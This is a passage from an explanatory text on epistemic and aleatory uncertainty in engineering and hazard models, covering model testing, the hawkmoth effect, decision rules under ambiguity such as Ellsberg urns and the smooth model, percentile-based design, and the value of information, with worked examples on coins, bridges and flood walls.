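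Volcanic hazard models are harder to test, because one eruption can cover every nearby site with ash. Marzocchi and colleagues say a test requires a proper experimental concept, a model that includes both kinds of uncertainty, and enough independent data. In 2021 they knew of no volcanic hazard model that met all three requirements. They suggest grouping similar volcanoes around the world, though the modeller then has to justify treating them as exchangeable.

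### Checking before and after fitting

The test with 50 years of records is a prior predictive check. It compares the data with predictions from the distribution the modeller held before seeing the data. A posterior predictive check fits the model to the data, simulates new data sets from the fitted model, and tests whether the real data set looks unusual among them.

The two checks can give different results for the same record. Before fitting, the model gave 20 or more strong years in 50 a probability of 0.4%. Updating on a 50-year record with 20 strong years changes the beta distribution's parameters from 2 and 18 to 22 and 48, which raises the mean frequency from 0.10 to 0.31. The fitted model then gives 20 or more strong years in a new 50-year record a probability of about 19%. The original record no longer looks surprising because the model was fitted to it.

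Marzocchi and Jordan prefer prior checks for forecasting because they are more severe. The preference makes sense when people will rely on a forecast as published, since nobody can adjust it to fit events that haven't happened yet. With past data, however, the advantage can be illusory, because the experts who set the weights may already know the historical record, in which case a check against it is not really prior. *Atti del 42° Convegno Nazionale* (2024), the proceedings of an Italian geophysics conference, warns that such checks may not reflect how good a model is, because the amount of overfitting is often impossible to measure.

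Posterior checks are nevertheless the most common way to criticise Bayesian models, according to *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025). One reason is that modellers often choose a vague prior for convenience. A prior check would then mostly test that choice, even if a modest amount of data would make the prior irrelevant. A posterior check examines the fitted model, which the engineer will use.

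The statistician Andrew Gelman defends posterior checks as a way to bring falsification into Bayesian work, in remarks that Mayo (2016) discusses in *Gelman at the PSA*. He doesn't consider it a problem if a check can't fail because the model fits some feature of the data almost automatically. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), he says that a misfit is useful because it shows what to improve, and that the goal isn't to reject the model.

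Posterior checks work best on features that the parameters can't adjust to. Suppose that 11 of 50 years were strong and that those 11 were consecutive. The model would pass a check on the number of strong years. But if the years are exchangeable, every arrangement of 11 strong years is equally likely whatever the value of $\varphi$, and only 40 of about 37 billion arrangements put them in an unbroken run. A posterior check on the longest run would therefore reject the model, and the fault would lie in the judgement of exchangeability.

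Gelman's work also shows that Marzocchi and colleagues go too far when they say the Bayesian framework doesn't allow validation. Bayesians such as Lindley preferred to compare models, but nothing in Bayes' theorem prevents anyone from checking a single model against data. It seems sensible to use posterior checks while building a model, and then to test its forecasts on data not used to fit it.

### Small errors in nonlinear models

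A model can look almost perfect and still give very misleading probabilities. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate this with fish in a pond. Let $r_t$ be the fish population in week $t$ as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster uses the logistic map,

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t),$$

but the population really follows

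$$r_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,4r_t(1-r_t) + \varepsilon\,\frac{16}{5}\,r_t\left(1-2r_t^2+r_t^3\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

The two formulas never differ by more than 0.005 over one week. The gap is largest when the population is about 0.853 of the maximum, where the model predicts 0.50031 and the correct value is 0.49531.

The forecaster has only a rough measurement of today's population, so Frigg and colleagues represent the population by 1,024 possible starting values. They run all of them forward under both formulas and count how many land in each of 32 equal intervals. The two sets of results overlap fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they hardly overlap, with nearly all the model's probability on a pond less than half full and nearly all the correct results above half.

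This happens because the logistic map roughly doubles small differences each week, on average. An error of 0.005 doubled seven times is 0.64, which is most of the possible range. The 1,024 starting values account for uncertainty about the starting population, which grows the same way, but not for the error in the formula, which is a structural assumption. A forecaster with the correct formula and the same rough measurement would still give useful probabilities at eight weeks. Frigg and colleagues call the damage from the wrong formula the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting state grow.

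Bradley, Frigg and colleagues answer several objections in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*. The starting values were not specially chosen, since repeating the calculation with 2,047 starting distributions gave a similarly severe failure in about a third of cases, a milder one in another third, and fairly close agreement in the rest. Another objection is that only the long run matters, and the two distributions overlap again by about week 16. Bradley and colleagues reply that the distributions may not overlap again in other nonlinear systems, and that a changing climate has no settled long-run distribution.

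The most important objection is that real weather and climate models differ greatly from a formula for fish. Bradley and colleagues agree, but argue that the real models probably have worse structural errors. They put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks such models are immune, but concede that they have no conclusive argument for extending their result. This concession matters because the size of the effect depends on how much a system amplifies errors. In the footbridge model, for example, an error of 0.005 in the load stays an error of 0.005 in the margin between strength and load.

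Repeated forecasts can also reveal the problem. If the forecaster predicted the fish population eight weeks ahead many times, the population would often fall in intervals to which the model gave almost no probability. A test on those forecasts would reject the model, although one-week forecasts might show no problem for a long time. Treating $\varepsilon$ as unknown would give those outcomes some probability, but only a forecaster who had already thought of the missing term could do this. A single climate projection to 2080 has no comparable record of forecasts that far ahead.

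### When the data break the rules

A model can also fail a test because the data are faulty. Hydrologists often find that their measurements violate the conservation of mass, which their models obey. In 1799 the chemist John Dalton estimated that England and Wales received 36 inches of water a year as rain and dew but lost 43 inches through rivers and evaporation.

Beven (2019), in *Towards a methodology for testing models as hypotheses in the inexact sciences*, found the same problem in modern records from the River South Tyne in northern England. Five rain gauges, all with gaps in their records, cover a catchment of 332 square kilometres. For each storm, Beven calculated the runoff coefficient, the fraction of the rain that leaves as river flow. It averages 76% over a year, but in one storm it was 138%. The gauges recorded 6.28 mm of rain, and the river carried the equivalent of about 8.7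 mm. No model that conserves mass can reproduce that flow from the recorded rain.

One remedy is to multiply each storm's rainfall by an unknown correction factor and estimate the factors together with the model. Beven objects that the factors also compensate for faults in the model. In past studies the estimated distribution of the factors was very wide, which made predictions for new storms very uncertain.

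Beven instead sets limits of acceptability before running any model. For each storm, he finds the 100 past storms most similar in total rain and in river flow beforehand. If the storm has runoff coefficient $C_i$ and a similar one has $C_j$, then a flow of $Q_t$ at time $t$ might plausibly have been

$$Q_t\,\frac{C_j}{C_i}.$$

For example, if a storm's coefficient is 0.45 and the coefficients of similar storms range from 0.30 to 0.90, the limits run from two thirds of the observed flow to twice the observed flow. Beven gives the most similar storms more weight within this range. He also caps the coefficient at 1 when evaluating a model that conserves mass. For the storm with a coefficient of 138%, such a model passes only if its flow stays at or below about 72% of the observed flow.

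The method keeps every model whose predictions stay within the limits, which may include many quite different models. Critics object that it has no axiomatic foundation like probability theory's. Beven replies that ordinary likelihoods require strong assumptions about random errors, while errors in rainfall data can be arbitrary and rarely repeat. His method still relies on a judgement much like exchangeability, because it assumes that similar storms show what could have happened in this one. The limits can also be wide, so the method may keep a poor model until better data arrive.

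Beven argues that hydrologists learn more from rejecting every model than from accepting the best of a bad set. But he expects the SWAT model to remain popular despite failing such a test, because it is free and comes with a database of parameter values.

### What to do after a rejection

If the data seem sound, the modeller has to change the model. One way is to allow more possibilities. The bettor who saw 70 heads in 100 tosses could allow any chance of heads from 0 to 1 instead of only 0.5 and 0.99. With a flat prior, the expected chance of heads after those tosses would be about 0.70.

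Marzocchi and colleagues widened the uncertainty in a model of ash from Campi Flegrei, a volcano near Naples, without waiting for eruption data that might contradict it. Five versions of the model gave inconsistent distributions for the probability of heavy ashfall at one site, which suggested that each version understated its uncertainty. The researchers fitted a wider beta distribution to the average probabilities from the five versions.

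Widening the set of models may not be enough if they all share a fault. *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Zaccagnino and Sornette, 2026) points out that the spread among earthquake models measures how much they disagree, not how far they are from reality. It proposes multiplying each forecast by an uncertain factor, estimated from how the model's past errors change as earthquakes get larger. This factor acts much like the discrepancy term in a calibrated computer model. Because the largest earthquakes are too rare for a good test, the paper also scores models on agreement with physical evidence, such as measured deformation of the ground. Modellers still have to choose the criteria and how to weight them.

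The modeller can also move a quantity to the other category. The bettor assumed that every toss used the same coin. If someone had secretly picked a coin at random before each toss, the coin would be a varying quantity, and 70 heads in 100 would be unremarkable. A single coin with a 0.7 chance of heads would explain the count equally well. Another 1,000 tosses would probably distinguish the two explanations, because random picking should give about 745 heads and the single coin about 700.

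Adding an explanatory variable can move part of the variation in the opposite direction. Marzocchi and colleagues give the example of a site that is downwind of a volcano in winter but not in summer, where the modeller can estimate and test a separate frequency for each season.

All these repairs use the record that exposed the fault, so the repaired model will usually fit that record well. A severe test of the repaired model needs observations that the modeller didn't use to repair it.

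## Choosing an action under both kinds of uncertainty

An engineer with a well-tested model still has to decide whether to strengthen the bridge, close it or leave it alone. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good or bad each consequence is for the person deciding. For a single choice with no chance to learn more first, this rule does not depend on how much of the uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatory. Some engineers and economists think a good rule should, and have proposed alternatives.

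### Why the split drops out

Let $u(a, y)$ be the utility of taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. If we knew $\theta$, we would average $u(a, y)$ over the outcomes using $P(y \mid \theta)$. Since we don't know it, we also average over $\theta$, and we can do the two sums in either order:

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_y u(a,y)\,P(y\mid\theta) \;=\; \sum_y u(a,y)\sum_\theta P(y\mid\theta)\,P(\theta) \;=\; \sum_y u(a,y)\,P(y).$$

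The only distribution left on the right-hand side is the predictive distribution, $P(y)$. Two models with the same predictive distribution therefore give the same ranking of actions, even if they divide the uncertainty differently into epistemic and aleatory parts.

Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, a survey of how economists treat decisions when the right probability model is unknown, points out how much information can be lost by reducing uncertainty to a single probability. Suppose one coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, while another has a chance of heads very close to one half. We know very different things about the two coins, but for a single bet we assign both a 50% chance of heads.

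The outcome $y$ has to include everything that affects the utility. For 100 bets on the mystery coin, $y$ is the whole sequence of results, and its predictive distribution depends on the fact that all the tosses share one coin. The modeller therefore needs to separate the two kinds of uncertainty to calculate $P(y)$ correctly, and can ignore the distinction only afterwards. The result also requires the action to be fixed in advance. A bettor who could watch a toss before betting would learn something about the mystery coin, but nothing about a coin whose chance of heads was already known.

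### The million-dollar bet

Agrell and colleagues use the two coins to argue that averaging over epistemic uncertainty can lead to fragile decisions. A bettor can guess the result of one toss of the mystery coin, winning one million dollars if correct and losing one million if wrong. The expected gain from guessing heads is zero with the fair coin and 980,000 dollars with the 0.99 coin, which averages to 490,000 dollars. They say a decision based on this average is not robust, because the coin may well be fair, in which case the bettor has a 50% chance of losing a million dollars.

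We can test the argument by comparing the mystery coin with a coin that has a known 0.745 chance of heads. The known coin's expected gain is (0.745 − 0.255) × $1,000,000 = $490,000, the same as the mystery coin's. The chance of losing a million dollars is 25.5% for both, so a bettor who finds that chance too high for the mystery coin should also find it too high for the known one.

An ordinary dislike of large losses also gives no reason to prefer one bet to the other. Suppose utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Someone who owns 1.1 million dollars should then refuse both bets, because a loss would leave only 100,000 dollars, while someone who owns 2 million should accept both.

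A bettor who cares only about average gains does at least as well by betting on heads as by walking away, whichever coin it is, because the expected gain is zero even if the coin is fair. A bettor who accepts the known coin but refuses the mystery coin must dislike not knowing the chance of heads, a preference that expected utility leaves out.

### Ellsberg's urns and the worst-case rule

Daniel Ellsberg made this preference famous in 1961 with thought experiments about urns. In the version Marinacci sets out, urn I holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones. Urn II also holds 100 black and white balls, but in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of one ball wins one euro.

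Many people would rather bet on urn I, whether the bet is on black or white. No single probability of drawing black from urn II can explain both choices. Together they imply that black and white each have a probability below one half in urn II, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Economists call this preference for urn I ambiguity aversion.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits these choices. The decision maker considers a set $\Pi$ of probability distributions, calculates an action's expected utility under each of them, and judges the action by the lowest:

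$$V(a) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(a)].$$

If the set includes every possible mix of balls in urn II, a bet on either colour from that urn can't win in the worst case, while a bet on urn I always has an even chance.

For some bettors, this rule leads to the same conclusion as Agrell and colleagues'. For a person with 2 million dollars and logarithmic utility, betting on heads with the mystery coin changes expected utility by −0.14 if the coin is fair and by +0.39 if its chance of heads is 0.99. If the coin's chance of heads is known to be 0.745, the change is +0.13. Under the worst-case rule, this person therefore rejects the bet on the mystery coin and accepts the bet on the known one.

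The rule would still reject the mystery coin if the probability of its being fair were one in a million, because it uses probabilities only to decide which distributions belong in the set. The set is also hard to interpret. A larger set could mean that a person has less information or that the person is more cautious given the same information, as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji pointed out when they proposed a gentler rule.

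### The smooth model worked on the coin

Their rule, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keeps the probabilities of the unknowns but gives extra weight to bad cases. With a parameter $\theta$, it is

$$V(a) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\;\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}[u(a,Y)\mid\theta]\big).$$

The inner expectation averages over aleatory uncertainty. The function $\varphi$ transforms the expected utility for each $\theta$, and the outer sum averages the results over epistemic uncertainty. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected utility. If $\varphi$ is concave, meaning that it flattens as utility rises, it falls more for a value of $\theta$ that lowers expected utility than it rises for one that increases expected utility by the same amount. Klibanoff and colleagues use $u$ to represent attitudes to risk and $\varphi$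 to represent attitudes to ambiguity, so an economist can change one without changing the other.

A convenient choice is $\varphi(x) = -e^{-\lambda x}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means more aversion to ambiguity. Take the bettor with 2 million dollars again, and set $\lambda = 2$. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the change in expected utility for each coin, which is −0.144 for the fair coin and +0.394 for the 0.99 coin.
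2. Transform these values, which gives −1.333 and −0.454.
3. Average the transformed values, which gives −0.894, and reverse the transformation. The result is a utility gain of 0.056, which this bettor would also get from a gift of about 115,000 dollars.

The known coin is worth 267,000 dollars to the same bettor, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The mystery coin loses value as $\lambda$ increases.

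| Ambiguity aversion, $\lambda$ | Value of the mystery-coin bet |
|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | $267,000 |
| 2 | $115,000 |
| 4 | $4,000 |
| 5 | −$36,000 |
| Unlimited (worst-case rule) | −$268,000 |

This bettor refuses the mystery coin once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.1. The worst-case rule, at the bottom of the table, is the limit of the smooth rule, and Marinacci takes this as a sign of how extreme the worst-case rule is.

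For urn II, suppose every mix from 0 to 100 black balls is equally likely, and let $\varphi$ be the square root function. A bet on black is then worth the same as a bet on black from an urn known to hold about 44 black balls out of 100. The same is true of a bet on white, with the colors swapped, so the smooth model reproduces Ellsberg's pattern while still assigning probabilities to the mix.

Marinacci interprets a concave $\varphi$ as greater aversion to epistemic than to aleatory uncertainty. He suggests measuring a person's $u$ and $\varphi$ in the laboratory with lotteries and urns, then using them for other decisions. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later showed which basic assumptions about preferences lead to the smooth formula. They also studied the special case where the person believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution, as enough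 tosses would reveal the coin.

Marinacci applies the model to structural design. Suppose one design has a known failure probability of 1%, and another has a failure probability of either 0.1% or 1.9%, each equally likely. If they cost the same, expected utility ranks them equally. Der Kiureghian found this counter-intuitive in a 2008 paper, but concluded that aversion to uncertainty in a failure probability "is not logical". Marinacci replies that the indifference comes from taking the same attitude toward both kinds of uncertainty, which logic doesn't require. With a concave $\varphi$, the design with the known probability is better.

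Part of the intuition may come from imagining many bridges. If an agency builds 100 bridges to one design, the chance of four or more failures is about 2% for the design with a known failure probability and 6% for the design with an unknown one. An agency that especially wants to avoid multiple failures can therefore prefer the known design without any aversion to ambiguity. For a single bridge, the only remaining reason is dislike of an unknown probability.

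### Changing plans and refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity aversion leads to absurd behaviour when choices follow one another, though it looks harmless in a single choice. Their examples use an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. A winning bet pays 10 dollars, and we can treat dollars as utility.

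Someone who follows the worst-case rule would bet on "red or yellow" rather than "black or yellow". The chance of red or yellow is two thirds whatever the mix, so that bet is worth 6.67 dollars. The chance of black or yellow could be as low as one third, if there are no yellow balls, so that bet is worth only 3.33 dollars.

Now someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The person may keep the bet, which now wins only on red, or switch to black. Updating every distribution in the set gives black a probability between one third and one, and red a probability between zero and two thirds. Black has the better worst case, so the person switches and ends up with the bet that looked inferior at the start.

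If keeping the option to switch had cost a small fee, the person would have paid it and ended up with "black or yellow", which was available without the fee. Whatever the colour of the ball, the person would be worse off by the amount of the fee.

A person who foresees the switch can avoid it by refusing to hear whether the ball is yellow. They would then keep the bet worth $6.67 instead of switching to the one worth $3.33, so they would pay up to $3.33 to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that a statistician who chose to ignore available data should feel embarrassed.

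Someone disciplined enough to follow the original plan has a different problem, because money they have already spent can change which bet they make later. Suppose the person can pay a fee before the draw to win 10 dollars if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, they then bet on red or black, whether or not they paid. With a fee of 3 dollars, the best plan under the worst-case rule is to pay it and later bet on red. With a fee above 3.33 dollars, the best plan is to keep the money and later bet on black. After hearing "not yellow", the person has the same information and the same choice in both cases. The cases differ only in whether the person has paid the fee, which is a sunk cost that economists teach students to ignore.

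Al-Najjar and Weinstein say these problems affect every model that treats Ellsberg's choices as rational in this way, including the smooth one. They suggest that the choices come from a habit that works well elsewhere. If a stranger fills an urn and offers a bet on it, it is sensible to be suspicious, because the stranger may have chosen the mix to make the bettor lose. People may carry that suspicion into an experiment where nobody is manipulating the odds.

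Defenders of ambiguity aversion accept the examples but dispute what they show. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, argues that refusing free information reflects a trade-off between the value of the information and the difficulty of sticking to a plan after receiving it. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that ambiguity aversion has not explained how Ellsberg's choices could be rational. He proposes that a rational person should instead aim for robust choices, which he argues can legitimately depend on the other options available.

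Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a partial repair for the worst-case rule in 2003. They enlarge the set of distributions so that the choice the rule favors before the announcement is still the one it favors afterward. In the urn example, the enlarged set has to combine "no yellow balls" with "if the ball isn't yellow, it is certainly black", which describes an urn with only black balls. The bet on "red or yellow" then has no chance of winning in the worst case, so the person chooses "black or yellow" from the beginning and never switches. But the person knows that only 40 of the 120 balls are black, so the enlarged set includes an urn they know is impossible. The repair also depends on knowing in advance what information will arrive and when.

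For decisions about public safety, the aversion to information seems a serious defect, because an engineer who followed such a rule could have a reason to leave a free inspection report unopened. The probabilities of the fixed unknowns are still a legitimate concern, since the 50% probability of each coin might rest on very little evidence. The engineer can address this by finding the probability at which the decision would change. For the bettor with 2 million dollars, expected utility favours the bet whenever the probability of the 0.99 coin is above about 27%. The choice is robust if every reasonable estimate is above that, and otherwise it depends on a judgement that the bettor should examine more closely.

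### Designing to a high percentile

Engineers often build in caution more simply, by using a high percentile of the failure probability instead of its average. Agrell and colleagues recommend a conservative value of $\theta$ for this purpose, and use $P(\theta)$ to show how conservative it is.

The girder that a designer plans to buy from a steelworks shows how such a rule works. With an uncertain mean strength, its failure probability had an average of 0.0058 and a 95th percentile of 0.022. If a design code sets a limit of 0.01, the average meets it but the 95th percentile does not. To bring the 95th percentile within the limit, the designer could order girders whose expected mean strength is 53.3 instead of 50. Enough tests to reduce the standard deviation of the mean strength from 5 to 3 would also work, provided the estimate stayed at 50.

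The rule therefore protects the public from a design whose true failure probability is far above the limit, and it gives the designer a reason to collect data. This protection matters most when many bridges will use the same design and would share any mistake in it.

Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010), in *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, show when a percentile is the best single estimate. Suppose someone has to report a number $d$ for an unknown quantity. Each unit by which $d$ is too low costs $C_1$, and each unit by which it is too high costs $C_2$. Raising $d$ slightly saves $C_1$ if the quantity is above $d$ and costs $C_2$ if it is below. At the best value the two effects balance, which gives

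$$P(\text{quantity} < d) = \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}.$$

The 95th percentile is therefore the right estimate if an underestimate causes 19 times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size. If the loss grows with the square of the error in either direction, the average is the right estimate. Keller and colleagues warn that analysts who adopt a standard estimate also adopt a loss function, often without noticing.

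A dam builder has to choose a height before knowing the river's highest level. If each metre of missing height costs 99 times as much as each metre of unnecessary height, the best height is the 99th percentile of the predictive distribution of that level. Suppose the yearly highest level varies around a long-run mean with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The builder estimates that mean at 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.75 metres, and both distributions are normal. The predictive standard deviation is then $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ metres, and the best height is 7.9 metres. Ignoring the uncertainty about the mean would give 7.3 metres.

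A builder who took the 95th percentile of the mean, and then the 99th percentile of the level given that mean, would choose 8.6 metres. At the stated costs that dam is too high, because the costs already reflect how much worse a flood is than wasted concrete, and the predictive distribution already includes the uncertainty about the mean.

A high percentile isn't always cautious, either. For a girder already in place, the 95th percentile was 0.0019, about a third of the average, because it didn't reflect the small chance that the girder was very weak.

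Percentile rules can also misdirect safety spending. Suppose an agency can afford to strengthen only one of two bridges, and doing so would eliminate that bridge's risk of failure. Engineers have studied one bridge thoroughly and know that it has a 0.4% chance of failing each year. They know less about the other. It has a 90% probability of being sound, with a yearly failure probability of 0.01%, and a 10% probability of having a flaw that raises this to 1%.

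| | Average yearly failure probability | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Well-studied bridge | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Little-studied bridge | 0.11% | 1.00% |

Ranking the bridges by 95th percentile puts the little-studied one first, but strengthening the well-studied one prevents almost four times as many failures on average. Across 1,000 such pairs, if the unknowns are independent between bridges, strengthening the well-studied bridges would prevent about 4 failures a year, and strengthening the little-studied ones would prevent 1.1. If the probability of a flaw were 4% instead of 10%, the little-studied bridge's 95th percentile would drop to 0.01%. The ranking would then not reflect the flaw, although the flaw would still account for about four fifths of that bridge's average risk.

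MacGillivray (2020), in *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards*, argues that questions about how cautious to be should not influence a hazard estimate, because that would undermine its objectivity. He would leave them to the decision analysis, where people can state their values and trade-offs openly. Some philosophers disagree, and think risk assessors should consider social and ethical values even when they assign probabilities to models.

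The bridge example supports MacGillivray's view. An agency that receives average failure probabilities can still give extra weight to lives lost, or to several bridges failing at once. If it receives only 95th percentiles, it can't recover the averages and may not realise that its ranking partly reflects how little study each bridge has had.

### How people respond in experiments

Experiments generally confirm Ellsberg's prediction, but the preference depends on whether people see both bets or only one. In 1995 the psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked students what they would pay for a bet that won $100 if they correctly guessed the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. One bag held equal numbers of red and black chips, and the other held an unknown mix. Students who priced both bets offered an average of $24.34 for the known bag and $14.85 for the unknown one. The gap disappeared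 among students who saw only one bag, who offered an average of $17.94 for the known bag and $18.42 for the unknown one.

People in this experiment seem to have disliked an unknown chance mainly when they could compare it with a known one. That makes ambiguity aversion look less like a stable preference that researchers could measure with urns and then apply to decisions about bridges. The preference can also change when people face losses, and some experiments find that most people then prefer the unknown chances. This is a problem for basing safety rules on these preferences, since safety decisions are mostly about losses.

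In *Ambiguity Aversion with Three Outcomes*, Chen and Schonger tested the models with bets that have three possible prizes. The economist Mark Machina had devised two such bets, and four leading theories, including the smooth model and the worst-case rule, predict that people will be indifferent between them. In three experiments, online and in the laboratory, people instead preferred the bet with ambiguity about the low prizes to the one with ambiguity about the high prizes, the opposite of what Machina had expected.

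David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Gülden Ülkümen reported in 2017 that people also give more extreme probabilities, closer to 0 or 1, for events they think someone could know in advance than for events they see as random. In one study, participants judged basketball games between teams with given tournament rankings. Those who considered basketball results more knowable gave more extreme probabilities, even though participants broadly agreed about which teams were stronger. The researchers found the same effect when they changed only how randomly they selected the events.

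This could matter when an engineer asks experts for $P(\theta)$. An expert who thinks of a defect as a fact that a good inspector could find may give a more confident answer than one who, from the same evidence, thinks of it as bad luck in manufacturing. The expected-utility result assumes that the probabilities are sound, so this bias affects the decision even for someone who is not averse to ambiguity.

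### Matching the response to the uncertainty

Separating epistemic from aleatory uncertainty is most clearly useful when an engineer is coming up with actions to compare. Some actions address both kinds of uncertainty, while others mainly address one.

| Response | Against aleatory uncertainty | Against epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Helps | Helps |
| Pooling many cases | Helps if the cases vary separately | Helps only if the cases don't share the unknown |
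| Monitoring | Helps if it gives a warning in time | Helps if it reveals the unknown |
| Reversible choice | Helps if a warning comes first | Helps if the owner can learn and then change course |

A safety margin is the simplest response because it needs no further information. Raising the mean strength of the steelworks' girders by 10 units would reduce the average failure probability from 0.0058 to about 0.0004. But a margin costs money on every bridge, including those that turn out not to need it.

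Pooling, as insurers do, costs less, but it fails against an error that all the policies share.

Monitoring can serve either purpose, depending on what it measures. A load test on the footbridge gives information that will still be useful next year, while a wind forecast lets the owner close the bridge before a storm.

The ability to reverse a choice is most valuable when experience will reveal a quantity that is fixed but unknown. Suppose each ticket for a coin toss costs 70 cents and pays a dollar on heads, and the bettor can commit to 100 tosses. The expected gain is 4.50 dollars with either the mystery coin or a coin with a known 0.745 chance of heads. Now suppose the bettor may stop after the first toss. With the known coin, the option to stop is worth nothing, because one toss doesn't change the odds of the rest. With the mystery coin, the bettor should stop after a tail and continue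 after a head, which raises the expected gain to about 9.30 dollars.

Engineers can build the same kind of flexibility into a structure. A sea wall with foundations wide enough to carry another metre of height costs more at the start, but it lets the owner wait for several years of wave records before deciding whether to add that metre.

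## Deciding whether to gather information before acting

The sea wall's owner can learn about the waves by waiting, but gathering most information takes resources or disrupts service. A load test closes a bridge for a day, and a laboratory test takes steel and staff time. The engineer has to decide whether to run a test before knowing its result, so the choice depends on how much the information would improve the final decision on average.

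### The value of information

Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), worked out how to put a price on data before collecting them. Let $Z$ be whatever we might learn, such as a gauge reading. Without it, we choose the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, as in the previous section. With it, we can choose the best action for each possible $Z$. The value of information is the difference between the two averages:

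$$V(Z) = \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,Y)\mid Z]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,Y)].$$

The value of perfect information about an unknown quantity, $V(Z)$, is the value of learning its exact value, $Z$. The University of Illinois lecture *ECE 307*, on engineering decisions, describes perfect information as coming from a clairvoyant who is always right. A noisy measurement can't be worth more than learning the exact value, because anyone who knew the exact value could add the noise themselves.

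Free information never has a negative value for someone who maximises expected utility, since they can always ignore it and do what they had planned. Janina Hosiasson proved this in 1931, and I. J. Good made the result well known in 1967. The usual proof assumes that an observation makes something certain. *The Value of Knowledge* discusses observations that only make a claim more probable, like a glimpse in poor light. An engineer can usually satisfy the proof's assumption by treating a gauge's reading as the observation, instead of the depth it measures.

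Ronald Howard introduced the clairvoyant in 1966 with the example of a company bidding for a contract. Suppose the company's cost could be anything from $0 to $1 million and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million, with all values equally likely and the two independent. The best bid is $1.25 million, which wins 37.5% of the time and gives an expected profit of about $281,000.

Learning its own cost before bidding would be worth only about $10,000 to the company, because the best bid would still be between $1 million and $1.5 million. Learning the rival's bid would be worth about $281,000, because the company could then bid just below it, or stay out if it was too low. Learning both would be worth about $302,000, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values. An engineer therefore can't always value a set of measurements by adding up their individual values.

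### What a bettor should pay to learn

In the million-dollar bet, the average gain from each guess depends on the coin.

| | Fair coin | 0.99 coin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess heads | 0 | $980,000 | $490,000 |
| Guess tails | 0 | −$980,000 | −$490,000 |

Guessing heads is at least as good as guessing tails with either coin. For a bettor who cares only about average gains, learning which coin it is therefore has no value, even though it would remove all the epistemic uncertainty.

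If we replace the fair coin with one that lands heads with chance 0.2, guessing tails on that coin gains $600,000 on average, and guessing heads loses the same amount. A bettor who doesn't know which coin it is should still guess heads, for an average gain of $190,000. Knowing the coin would let the bettor make the better guess for each one, which raises the average gain to $790,000. That knowledge is now worth $600,000.

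Knowing the result of the toss itself in advance would guarantee a million-dollar win in the original bet, so it would be worth $510,000. But no test in the model reveals that result before the bet. Information is worth buying only if it is available before the decision and could change the choice.

Whether information can change the choice depends on the person's preferences. The bettor with $2 million and logarithmic utility would rather walk away than bet on a fair coin. If walking away is allowed, that bettor should pay up to about $165,000 to learn which coin it is.

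The value of information also depends on what other actions are available. Agrell and colleagues extend the game by letting the bettor buy test flips at $10,000 each, or a new coin for $100,000. The new coin is again equally likely to be either type, so buying it and guessing heads is worth $390,000 on average. A bettor who learns that the first coin is fair should therefore replace it. The option to replace the coin raises the value of learning its type from zero to half of $390,000, or $195,000, even for someone who cares only about average gains.

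Test flips provide part of this information. Suppose the bettor chooses the number of flips in advance and can replace the coin once, without testing the new one.

| Test flips | Value before paying for them | Added by the last flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95,000 | $95,000 |
| 2 | $140,000 | $46,000 |
| 3 | $162,000 | $21,000 |
| 4 | $171,000 | $9,000 |
| Unlimited | $195,000 | |

The bettor should buy three flips, because the fourth adds less than it costs.

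### Choosing between three protection systems

Straub and colleagues apply the same calculation to three protection systems, which we can picture as flood walls of increasing strength. A wall prevents all damage until the load $S$, the highest demand on it during its life, exceeds its capacity $R_a$. After that, the damage grows in proportion to the excess:

$$\text{damage} = C_F \times \max(S - R_a,\ 0).$$

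The load is the only aleatory quantity. The fixed unknowns are the three capacities, the damage $C_F$ per unit of excess, and a parameter $M$ that sets the general level of the load. The owner wants to minimize the sum of building cost and expected damage.

| System | Average capacity | Building cost (million euros) | Expected damage (million euros) | Total (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
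| 1 | 10 | 13 | 5.31 | 18.31 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 0.84 | 15.84 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 0.12 | 17.12 |

System 2 is the best choice given current knowledge. The damage under each system depends on that system's own capacity, not on the capacities of the other two. All the unknowns matter much less for systems 2 and 3 than for system 1, because the stronger walls seldom fail. To find out what was worth measuring, Straub and colleagues calculated the value of learning each fixed unknown exactly and the probability that doing so would change the choice.

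| Unknown | Value of learning it | Probability of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of system 1 | €459,000 | 36% |
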